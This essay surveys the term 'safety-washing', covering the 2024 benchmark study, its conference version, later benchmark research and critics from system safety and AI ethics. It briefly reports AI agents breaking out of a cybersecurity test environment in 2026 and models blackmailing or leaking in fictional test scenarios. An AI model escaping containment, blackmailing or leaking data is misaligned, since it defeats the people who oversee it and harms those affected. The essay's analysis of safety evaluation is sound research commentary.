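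The same problem affects *Safetywashing*'s criticism of scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. The paper classifies GPQA and QuALITY as oversight benchmarks and finds that scores on both closely follow capabilities. But researchers use these questions in experiments that may test whether a person can reach the right answer with an unreliable AI system's help. The system's score when it works alone doesn't measure that. The high correlations are a good argument against using GPQA scores as evidence of safety, but a poor argument against oversight research in general.

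#### Low correlations and old models

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. Safety scores assigned by rolling dice would usually have a low correlation with capabilities, but they wouldn't measure safety. A benchmark designer could also get a low correlation by adding irrelevant or confusing questions. Other researchers would still have to check whether the benchmark predicts the kind of harm it is supposed to measure.

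A safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities can be low because the test has become too easy. Most of the models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, so small differences between them decided their ranking. The benchmark's correlation with capabilities was 46.7% for chat models and 25.8% for base models, but these figures are weak evidence about whether moral judgement is separate from capabilities.

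The number of models also limits how much the lower figures can show. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% among 26 unrelated models is compatible with a true value from about 0% to 70%. For a correlation of 80%, the range is about 60% to 90%. The real uncertainty is probably greater because many of the models are closely related, including eight from the Qwen1.5 family. The study's highest correlations are therefore fairly reliable, but some of the tests it classes as low might belong in the middle.

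All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the main analysis includes only models that researchers could download. Ren and colleagues left out closed models, which people can use only through a company's own service, partly because they couldn't obtain all the probabilities they needed. They did calculate a capabilities score for one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it was clearly higher than the score of every downloadable chat model in the study. They did not show whether their correlations would hold among models that capable.

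The correlations can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues thought that some older tests of misleading inputs might have measured something separate from capabilities in earlier models but no longer did. They recommended that developers regularly recheck safety benchmarks as training methods change. The 2024 figures can't show whether a company that reports a TruthfulQA score for a new model is safety-washing, since the benchmark may rank new models quite differently.

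## How later research took up or dropped the word

Ren and colleagues also published their study in the datasets and benchmarks track of the NeurIPS 2024 conference. The conference version keeps the title *Safetywashing*, but the word does not appear in its abstract, argument or conclusion. Later benchmark researchers have mostly avoided the word too, citing the study's findings without repeating the accusation. Elsewhere, people still use the word in its older sense, to describe a company misleading the public.

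### The conference version

The preprint's abstract makes a vague accusation, since calling capability improvements "misrepresented" implies that somebody misrepresents them. In the conference abstract, Ren and colleagues start by observing that benchmark scores tend to rise with a model's scale, roughly the computing power and data that go into it. They then cite the "Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to outperform others. This supports the preprint's advice to put less effort into problems that more capable models will probably solve.

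The body of the paper also leaves out the preprint's account of how famous researchers, publicity and grant applications produce safety-washing, and its advice to developers to "avoid safetywashing". Instead, Ren and colleagues warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistaken belief that two things must be different because they have different names. People can make this mistake without anyone causing it on purpose, for example by thinking that a truthfulness benchmark measures something other than general capabilities when it doesn't.

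The conference version also omits the preprint's criticism of verbal arguments from alignment theory. It mentions a debate about whether scores on particular safety datasets correlate with scale and proposes settling it by measurement, but it doesn't attribute the confusion to theorists.

The paper recommends that researchers choose safety benchmarks whose scores have a low correlation with capabilities, and that they develop safety methods that raise this correlation. These recommendations are consistent because the aim is to find a problem that scale won't solve and then invent a training method that makes scale solve it. For example, one test measures whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. Among base models, the more capable ones did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −25%. Among chat models, which have had further training, the correlation was 55%.

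The preprint also recommended judging safety techniques partly by whether they tie safety to scale, but the conference version emphasizes this much more. The idea makes it harder to use a high correlation as evidence of safety-washing, because successful safety research could equally produce one.

The main results are similar in both versions. Among chat models, TruthfulQA's correlation is 81% in the preprint and 83% in the conference version, while that of ETHICS is 82% and 80%. The weaker correlations differ more between versions. For BBQ's ambiguous questions about social groups, the correlation changes from −37% to 29%.

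The two versions also differ over the Brier score. In the preprint, the score followed accuracy almost perfectly, which was the study's most convincing example, but the conference version leaves this result out. In an appendix to that version, Ren and colleagues describe calibration as generally uncorrelated with capabilities, and say that by the Brier score it may even get slightly worse in more capable models. The preprint compared the score with accuracy on the same questions, while the conference version compared it with general capabilities, which may explain part of the difference.

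### The announcement on the Alignment Forum

The team announced the study on the Alignment Forum in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The announcement doesn't contain the word "safetywashing" either, except in the paper's title, but the disagreement with alignment theory is prominent. The team wrote that intuitive arguments from alignment theory had predicted the correlations poorly and were "ultimately counterproductive".

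Further down, the team narrowed its criticism to abstract arguments, with several deductive steps, that claim to show how deep learning will behave. Its example was someone who argues from intuition that nobody needs to worry about making models robust to attack. The team did not object to philosophical work in general, and it credited early theorists with the useful notion of corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it.

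In the announcement, the team also gave a more urgent reason to care about the correlations. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, safety researchers may have only limited computing power, and the team didn't want them to use it on goals that amount to making systems more intelligent. Without clear standards, they wrote, priorities would depend on "random social accidents", such as which ideas a popular person supports or a grantmaker finds exciting. This resembles the criticism of "safety by association" in the preprint, but the harm described here is wasted effort rather than a misled public.

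#### Objections in the comments

One commenter questioned whether correlation was the right statistic, suggesting that people can use a measure for safety-washing if and only if it "increases a lot when you increase capabilities". Suppose two safety benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.9 with capabilities, but between the weakest and the strongest model, scores rise from 70% to 72% on one and from 30% to 90% on the other. The 60-point rise would make a much more impressive advertisement than the 2-point rise. The slope of a line fitted to the scores captures this difference, because it equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the benchmark scores and divided by the spread of the capabilities scores.

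A member of the team replied that they had chosen correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark, and hadn't thought closely about slopes. The team member agreed that if scores barely change with capabilities, a technique aimed at safety will usually stand out. The commenter seems to be right, because the study's rank correlations ignore the size of the differences between models, which an advertiser would care a great deal about.

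Another commenter objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI progress more than the benchmarks themselves. For instance, if developers removed hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's strong negative correlation could become positive without any change to its questions. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more safety-trained models in the analysis.

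The team member agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show an intrinsic connection, but defended them as "a practical starting point" for working out which safety problems will persist. The team member also suggested calculating them only among models trained in similar ways, or even within one family of models. This answer is reasonable for a funder deciding what to support, but less helpful in a dispute about safety-washing, where the accuser and the accused could each pick the models that suit them.

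The same commenter asked why the team had used principal component analysis instead of averaging the capabilities scores. The team member thought it was more principled to give more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but expected a plain average to produce very similar results.

The reply also mentions an earlier draft with more emphasis on classes of models, meaning groups trained with the same mix of techniques. The conference version has this emphasis and covers fewer models than the preprint (24 base and 22 chat models, against 27 and 26), so it may be based on a draft older than the preprint. If so, Ren and colleagues added the accusation in the preprint, when they presented the work to a wider public, rather than toning it down for the conference.

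### Different meanings in later papers

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the word in its older sense. They argue that a research project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, whether catastrophic or more ordinary, such as discrimination. One of their reasons is that if "safety" covered only future catastrophes, developers could talk about it "while resisting effective regulatory proposals". They call this safety-washing and credit the term to a 2023 article by the journalist Billy Perrigo, not to Scholl or to Ren and colleagues.

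Harding and Kirk-Giannini are worried about companies whose political actions contradict their public statements, not about benchmarks. They want a broader term, so that companies can't use distant dangers to avoid dealing with present harms. This is nearly the opposite of the remedy proposed on the forums, where Critch and Vaintrob wanted narrower terms such as "existential safety" so that companies couldn't attach the label to other work.

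A determined company could get around either remedy, by ignoring present harms under a narrow definition or by choosing whichever harm is cheapest to reduce under a broad one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention safety-washing only briefly, as a risk, and don't examine a case in which a narrow definition helped a company resist regulation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also conflicts with the 2024 study's. They count making a medical chatbot more accurate in order to protect patients as AI safety research, even if the method improves general capabilities just as much. The two definitions differ on whether an aim or a measured effect makes something safety research. A definition based on aims is easier to abuse because aims are easy to profess, but it doesn't exclude work that prevents harm.

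Yu, Engelmann and colleagues cite both papers in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They adopt Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety but not the term safety-washing. They cite Ren and colleagues in an appendix for the point that scores "may primarily reflect upstream capabilities". The word "safetywashing" appears only in their bibliography, in the title of Ren and colleagues' study.

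Overlap with capabilities is a minor part of Yu and colleagues' criticism of 210 safety benchmarks. They complain more generally that the scores have no established connection to real-world harm, so halving a model's toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm its users suffer. They also worry that good results can create "a false sense of security". Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned of the same thing in 2022, and Vaintrob of something very similar, but in Yu and colleagues' account bad measurement is enough to cause it.

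### Tests on newer models

The 2024 study covered only downloadable models, all now old. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the 2024 findings still hold. They ran 53 models from 31 families, including closed ones, on 17 capabilities benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. After excluding four benchmarks that had become too easy and four with formatting problems, they calculated rank correlations between the remaining 48.

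Unlike Ren and colleagues, Desai and colleagues didn't combine the capabilities benchmarks into a single score. They grouped benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group agreed with one another more than with those in other groups. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with others in their own group. Desai and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues as having found this too, but they don't use the word "safetywashing".

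They checked the result by looking at individual questions. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, one ability score per model should predict its answers on both about as well as two separate scores do. The team measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an ethics benchmark was paired with a capabilities benchmark, separate scores improved prediction by only 0.012, the same as for two capabilities benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with tests of whether they refuse harmless ones.

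Desai and colleagues also analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released afterwards, and their findings held for both groups. This removes much of the doubt about whether the 2024 results applied only to older models.

Privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores had strong negative correlations with capabilities, however, so these tests, like WMDP, give little opportunity for safety-washing.

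#### Benchmarks for AI agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), testing up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They capitalize "Safetywashing" as the name of the 2024 study and call the problem itself "capability confounding".

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Its correlation with capabilities depended on the scoring method. Across 20 models, the official score, F1, had a 76% correlation with MMLU, the broad knowledge test. Specificity, the share of safe records a model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only 16%. On the first nine models the team tested, that correlation had been 85%, so a small sample would have been badly misleading.

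Another weakness of the F1 score is that a program can get a respectable score by always answering "unsafe". F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The program's recall is 1 because it catches every unsafe record, and its precision is 0.527 because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer could get this safety score without improving either safety or capabilities, and a capabilities correlation is not designed to detect that.

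Wang and colleagues also compared the models' average standing on MMLU and GPQA, the graduate-level science test, with their behaviour in other settings. More knowledgeable models were better at completing ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44% among 21 models). The latter correlation weakened to −16% among 40 models, though the data were too limited to establish that the relationship had changed. More knowledgeable models were only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks among the original 21 models (8%) and somewhat better among 41 (34%).

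These results support the 2024 study's claim that some safety properties do not simply improve with capabilities. But both knowledge tests use exam-style questions, so they may not measure the planning and tool use that matter most for agents.

### A test without a culprit

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) gave the word a clear moral meaning, warning that organisations "may mislead others into believing" that they are reducing risk when they are not. The definition in the conference version of the 2024 study requires only a benchmark and a group of models, and doesn't depend on anyone being misled.

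The technical idea has spread without the word "safety-washing". Yu and colleagues and Desai and colleagues discuss overlap with capabilities under the heading of "construct validity", the social-science term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Because that term was already established, benchmark researchers had little need for a new one that also carries a moral accusation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do use the word for a practice, but they still mean deception. None of the four papers uses "safety-washing" as an ordinary name for a high capabilities correlation, though four papers are too few to establish a trend.

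One advantage of the technical approach is that outsiders can use it without knowing anyone's motives. All five members of Wang's team are independent researchers, and they tested the models through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of processing on advanced chips, but they have published their data, so someone designing a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with fairly little computing. Researchers can also discover that their own benchmark tracks capabilities without being accused of dishonesty.

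Still, two people who run the test can get different answers. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues recalculated the correlations using only mathematics, only knowledge or only common-sense benchmarks as the measure of capabilities:

| Safety benchmark | Mathematics | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ETHICS | 61.8% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 61.1% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| AdvGLUE | 37.0% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
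| CrowS-Pairs | 31.1% | −2.3% | 36.3% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −68.6% | −57.5% |

AdvGLUE tests whether models can cope with deliberately misleading changes to language tasks. Its correlation with mathematics is below the preprint's 40% threshold for a low correlation, but its correlation with knowledge is well above that threshold. A critic and a company could therefore both report honest figures and disagree about whether the benchmark is suspect. The results for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and sycophancy depend much less on which subject is used for the comparison.

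A low correlation can also be an artefact of how a test is scored. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by another AI model tend to resemble one another. In one analysis, sharing this format predicted the similarity between two benchmarks much better than sharing a subject did. A safety test might therefore look independent of capabilities partly because it uses a different kind of grader.

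The technical approach leaves out who misled whom. Ren and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind in the preprint for presenting part of the BBQ bias benchmark as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They also report that BBQ is often the only bias score companies publish for a new commercial model. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be sexist, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

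A company that relied on this score before July 2024 could easily have made an honest mistake. One that does so now has less excuse, although it may only be reporting the same figure as its competitors. To decide whether it is safety-washing, a critic would have to look at what the company tells customers the score means, what its staff know about the problem, and whether they chose not to publish better evidence about bias.

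## How AI ethics and system-safety critics turned the charge on AI safety

In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, a critic from outside the AI safety field used the term against the field itself. The piece came out on 23 November, three weeks after the British government's summit at Bletchley Park and eight months before Ren and colleagues posted their study. Scholl and Vaintrob had worried about people who pretend to do AI safety work, but this piece dismisses much of the work itself as a "safety veneer".

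Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology almost certainly wrote the piece, although it twice quotes Dobbe as though somebody else had written it. The Dutch magazine iBestuur lists an article under Dobbe's name with nearly the same title in Dutch, *‘Safety Washing’ bij de AI Safety Summit in het Verenigd Koninkrijk*. Dobbe had worked in systems and control engineering for over ten years, and much of the argument comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system in use and was developed in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

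Dobbe put "safety washing" in quotation marks both times, without defining it or naming a source. Dobbe may have taken the term from the forums or adapted it from "ethics washing". A use in 2023 does little to confirm jacquesthibs's recollection of hearing the term in 2018.

The piece combines two complaints that critics of AI safety often make together. One is that the field uses the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. The other is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harm that AI systems already cause. The two complaints need different evidence, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

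### The guests at Bletchley Park

Dobbe thought world leaders' participation in the summit had legitimized the wrong agenda. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk, whom Dobbe accused of ignoring regulatory standards and safety engineers' advice at Tesla and Twitter. Groups already being harmed by AI systems were not invited. Dobbe also cited Politico's reporting that policy fellows were promoting concern about existential risk inside the British and American governments. Billionaires funded the fellows, and Dobbe said most of these donors subscribed to effective altruism.

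This might explain how the agenda spread, but it doesn't show that the agenda was wrong. Donors also pay for research on algorithmic discrimination, and that is no reason to reject its findings.

Dobbe's accusation covers companies, governments and donors, and it is unclear whether it includes intent. Dobbe blamed "faulty and dangerous assumptions", which people can hold sincerely, but also wrote that OpenAI didn't care at all about the harm its operations cause.

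### Reliable software can be unsafe

OpenAI had recently set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Dobbe complained that OpenAI's techniques used human feedback to make a model's output more acceptable and reliable, even though the history of safety engineering shows that more reliable software isn't necessarily safer.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, explained this more fully, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Engineers can check whether a component is reliable by examining it alone, but to find out whether it is safe, they have to look at how it interacts with its users and surroundings. A facial recognition system can identify people accurately and still do grave harm if its owner uses it to marginalise them. Conversely, aircraft fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts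 because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

These examples show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, but it still matters. Pilots can cope with a wrong forecast partly because other things on the aircraft work. If nobody checks what an AI system does, its reliability matters much more. Dobbe accepted in 2025 that training on human feedback might make a model more reliable, and objected only to claiming safety on the basis of such techniques alone. The objection is fair, and critics can apply it by checking whether a developer has presented a more reliable model as a safe product.

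### Models that nobody can vouch for

The strength of steel limits what an engineer can build with it. Software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they often add more software instead of redesigning the system. Leveson called this the "curse of flexibility". She thought the worst problems arise when nobody understands what a program should do, or even what it shouldn't do.

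Dobbe considers large generative models an extreme case. They have an unusually wide range of uses, their developers don't fully understand how they work, and other companies build products on them without being able to inspect them. In 2023, Dobbe concluded that a "safe frontier model" was an oxymoron. (A frontier model is a highly capable general model that could have dangerous abilities.) Dobbe said the same of "safe general-purpose AI" in 2025, but answered the question of whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe with only "In some ways, yes". Dobbe advised using simpler models in many safety-critical settings. This advice is more convincing than the claim that a safe general model is an oxymoron, since a general model that drafts letters for somebody to read and correct can be safe enough for that job.

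In the 2023 piece, Dobbe also claimed that the real safety risks of complex models have "nothing to do with" capabilities or intelligence. That claim now looks wrong. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test environment, according to press coverage listed by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Less capable agents would have been much less likely to escape. But the environment also failed to contain them, which supports Dobbe's broader point that people have to examine the system around a model as well as the model.

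Dobbe expected certifying or licensing frontier models to make matters worse, because a certificate could help companies keep their models secret, while the dangers would emerge only in use. Dobbe's example was the 2008 salmonella scandal at the Peanut Corporation of America. A certification system existed, but when peanuts tested positive, the chief executive, Stewart Parnell, ordered staff to retest them until the result was negative. The company also reused old negative results. Nine people died, and in 2015 Parnell was sentenced to 28 years in prison.

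Retesting can make a false negative much more likely. If a test detects contamination in a bad batch 80% of the time, and each result is independent of the others, a company that tests the batch once has a 20% chance of a false negative. If it can test up to ten times and report only a negative, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Dobbe feared that AI companies would retest their models for misinformation or hate speech in much the same way.

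The peanut case is a good argument for independent testing and making companies disclose every result. It is a weaker argument against certification in general, particularly for someone who recommends aviation as a model. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements. No standard assessment covers "generic" vehicles of every kind, and they think approving a general AI model for every use makes just as little sense. Their argument allows certification for a defined purpose.

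### Engineering terms without the engineering

Heidy Khlaaf had made the engineering charge eight months before Dobbe's piece. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) warned that misusing safety terms could mislead people and give them "a false sense of safety". This is close to Vaintrob's definition of safety-washing, but Khlaaf was mainly criticising confusion between technical communities.

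Khlaaf's main example was alignment. Engineers distinguish what a system is supposed to do from what it must not do to others in the process. A self-driving car, for instance, may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane but forced others to brake hard would meet only the first requirement. Khlaaf argued that value alignment is a requirement about meeting people's intentions, and that treating it as safety had let developers "abdicate safety".

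This is a good reason not to call a model safe just because it does what its users want. But Khlaaf went further and said that alignment shouldn't count as part of safety at all. That seems too strong by Khlaaf's own account, in which safety also covers harm from failed attempts to do what was intended. If a misaligned system could hurt people, preventing misalignment is one way to make it safer.

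Khlaaf's remedy was to define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly, and then assess hazards within it. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how likely and severe that harm is. A chatbot offered for every purpose has no such domain, so it has too many possible hazards to assess.

#### Safety cases and numbers

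In April 2025 Khlaaf, by then at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West made a harsher charge. They accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods with vague alternatives under the same names. They were particularly worried about military use, where officials might approve systems that display "only a veneer of safety". They acknowledged that people could weaken safety principles "purposely or inadvertently", so their charge doesn't depend on intent.

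Khlaaf and Myers West's clearest example is the safety case. In established use, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The acceptable level of risk has to be set separately, ideally through democratic decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set a target for how well its protections should work. A company that does this both chooses the standard and argues that it has met it.

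They contrasted this with safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective system may fail when needed. A level 1 system may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and a level 4 system between 0.001% and 0.01%. If a chemical plant would have a dangerous overpressure once every ten years, a level 2 shutdown system, which fails at most 1% of the time, reduces the expected accident rate from 0.1 a year to at most 0.001, or one in a thousand years. AI companies give no comparable figure when they claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe."

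Without such numbers, a developer can still argue honestly from the evidence it has. The charge of safety-washing is stronger if the developer uses a term such as "safety case" to suggest it has met an engineering standard when it hasn't.

#### Replies from AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers have adopted some of these methods as well as the vocabulary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed adapting safety cases from aviation and nuclear power, and defined one as an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". This is very close to the definition Khlaaf and Myers West defended six months later. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint therefore applies better to particular company frameworks than to everyone in AI safety who uses the term.

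The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts with nominees from 30 countries and several international organisations, also recommends system safety engineering. It recognises that accidents can happen even when no single component fails, and that assessments should include the context in which an AI system operates. Dobbe welcomed this but noted that the executive summary left out the recommendation, and that the report's discussion of remedies was mostly about technical fixes to models.

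Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much technical AI safety work resembles safety engineering, but they don't think the whole field has to belong to it, because some projects that aim to prevent harm from AI are not engineering. If they are right, a researcher who calls such a project "safety" isn't pretending to be an engineer. That accusation is much fairer against someone who borrows a technical term from engineering than against someone who merely uses the word "safety".

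Work that adopts engineering ideas can also be accused of safety-washing. The LessWrong post *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack* discusses research by the philosopher Dung and a colleague on "defense in depth", which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. Dung complained that there had been little systematic thinking about how to apply it to AI. A reader worried that the paper and the article about it "seem to be safety washing" because of what they implied about existing safety techniques for language models.

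Some critics still make the engineering charge, usually under names of their own. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that AI companies' safety frameworks make "the model secure, not the system safe". Security here means enforcing rules a system's owner has written, such as a rule that a model must not disable its safeguards. Safety means reducing the risk from the whole system to a level society will tolerate. A gun is secure in a safe that only its owner can open, but the owner can still take it out and shoot someone.

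Singhal grants that security measures can contribute to safety. For example, restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real-world risk, but doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Singhal calls the problem a fallacy, so a company could commit it without trying to fool anyone.

Dobbe had hoped that later summits would correct Bletchley's course, and by 2026 the criticism was at least on the agenda. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) summarises a session at the AI Impact Summit that February on why purely technical safety work is not enough. Speakers discussed how AI systems also fail because of the institutions and economic systems around them.

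### Whether existential risk distracts people

In March 2023, Khlaaf introduced the Trail of Bits paper on Twitter by complaining of the "rampant co-opting" of safety terms. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru combined the two charges when she recommended the paper there on 10 March as one about "actual safety" and called the co-opted "AI safety" the opposite.

Gebru (2022) had already criticised the field in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which WIRED published on 30 November 2022 (some copies are dated December). Gebru argued that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". Gebru went beyond the charge of distraction and claimed that the people who said they were preventing harm were helping to cause it. At the end of the essay, Gebru contrasted the "hypothetical AGI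 apocalypse" with Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for Māori and licensed the data so that Māori would benefit first.

Dobbe also made the distraction charge before the summit. In June 2023, the Dutch technology publication Computable (2023) reported Dobbe's view that AI developers and the companies that profit from AI were hijacking the debate about its dangers. Dobbe wanted the debate to focus on existing harm to people and the planet, but also thought the existential dangers were too important to leave to large technology companies.

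The summit drew more criticism of this kind. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) argued that the summit's idea of safety ignored people who had lost state benefits because of AI errors, or refugees who had lost asylum claims because of bad translations. It also described the summit as looking "hundreds of years" ahead, which was unfair, since companies were already building frontier models. Marsh wrote in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that Britain need not have fully backed the frontier-risk narrative.

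Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) were more moderate in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the same group. They took long-term risks seriously but thought that extreme optimism and pessimism both made AI harder to govern.

#### The survey experiments

The distraction charge includes the testable claim that people who hear about existential risk will worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

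Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current ones. Participants remained more worried about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential risk. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because the sample was large and the study compared groups that had read different headlines.

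In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and treats the result as showing that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". But the experiments measured what individuals said after reading a few headlines, not how governments set priorities or funders spend money.

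*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, distinguishes between individuals, who can easily worry about two things at once, and institutions, which have limited staff and meeting time. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction among individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Dobbe and the other critics of Bletchley mostly complained about institutions, so the experiments answer only part of their charge.

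Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to doubt that the public is being distracted. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearby harms, such as effects on jobs or mental health. Campaigns about extinction had not led to sustained public action. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to hold the public's attention, though it may work better on politicians.

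#### What researchers write about

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to help classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, three described racial harm in terms of safety.

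These figures show that safety research has grown quickly and mostly doesn't address the harms that concern Silva, but not that it displaced ethics research. Safety papers could have replaced papers on other subjects, such as image recognition, and ethics research might not have grown faster without them. A paper on preventing jailbreaks might also reduce discrimination or harassment without mentioning either. To establish displacement, researchers would need to trace money, staff or conference places that moved from ethics to safety.

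Even then, people would disagree about whether to call the change a distraction. Moving some money towards preventing catastrophe may be reasonable if the risk is large, but if the risk is negligible, that money could have helped people whom AI is harming now.

Distraction is also different from safety-washing. A researcher who sincerely fears extinction might draw attention away from discrimination without giving anyone a false impression of safety. A charge of safety-washing requires something more, such as a company talking about safety while it resists regulation, the conduct that worried Harding and Kirk-Giannini. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes a related pattern as ethics-washing, in which companies tend to favour words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" and avoid explicitly political language about justice. This concern about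 word choice does not depend on whether talk of extinction distracts anyone.

### The same team, accused from both sides

Vaintrob had warned that a company might say "safety" when it meant that its AI was unbiased and not hateful. Critics such as Gebru and Dobbe count discrimination among the harms that safety work should address, and consider the talk of future superintelligence misleading. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the same work is real safety work or safety-washing.

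A company could be accused of safety-washing whether it worked on current harms or future risks. Vaintrob could object if it assigned researchers to reduce bias because that was easier than preventing catastrophe, and Dobbe could object if it assigned them to control superintelligence while its current products unfairly denied people loans.

Yet the two sides sometimes accuse the same people. In January 2023, the reader of *Beware safety-washing* who complained of "existential safety washing" named OpenAI, and ten months later Dobbe criticised the company's superalignment team. The reader thought such teams gave false reassurance, while Dobbe thought this one was studying the wrong danger in the wrong way.

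The Paris summit of February 2025 also drew opposite complaints. *How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing* objected that the official statement paid only lip service to safety. *The Paris AI Summit* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) objected that the event still included references to existential risk, and that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had come to promote "AI safety" without making clear what they meant by it. Both complaints could be accurate, since the first concerns the statement governments signed and the second concerns what companies and speakers said at the summit.

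One of Dobbe's accusations was that OpenAI had publicly asked politicians for regulation while quietly lobbying against it. Both sides would recognise this as safety-washing if it is true. Anyone could check it against the company's public statements and lobbying records, without first deciding whether discrimination or extinction is the more important danger.

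## Accusations by journalists, campaigners and competing companies

Journalists, campaigners and competing companies often accuse AI companies of the kind of conduct Dobbe complained about, but they rarely call it safety-washing. They say a company is "lying", or that its precautions are "safety theater" or a "veneer". Some make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies exaggerate how dangerous AI is.

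### The word in the press

Dobbe's November 2023 piece for AlgoSoc, aimed at the governments and companies at the Bletchley Park summit, comes closest to a confirmed use of the word in the press, because the Dutch magazine iBestuur lists a version of the piece. But Dobbe is an academic and an outside contributor, so this doesn't show that the magazine's own journalists used the word.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini credited the term to a 2023 article by Billy Perrigo, which may also contain it. However, scholars sometimes cite an article for an example of a practice rather than for the practice's name, so their citation doesn't prove that Perrigo used the word.

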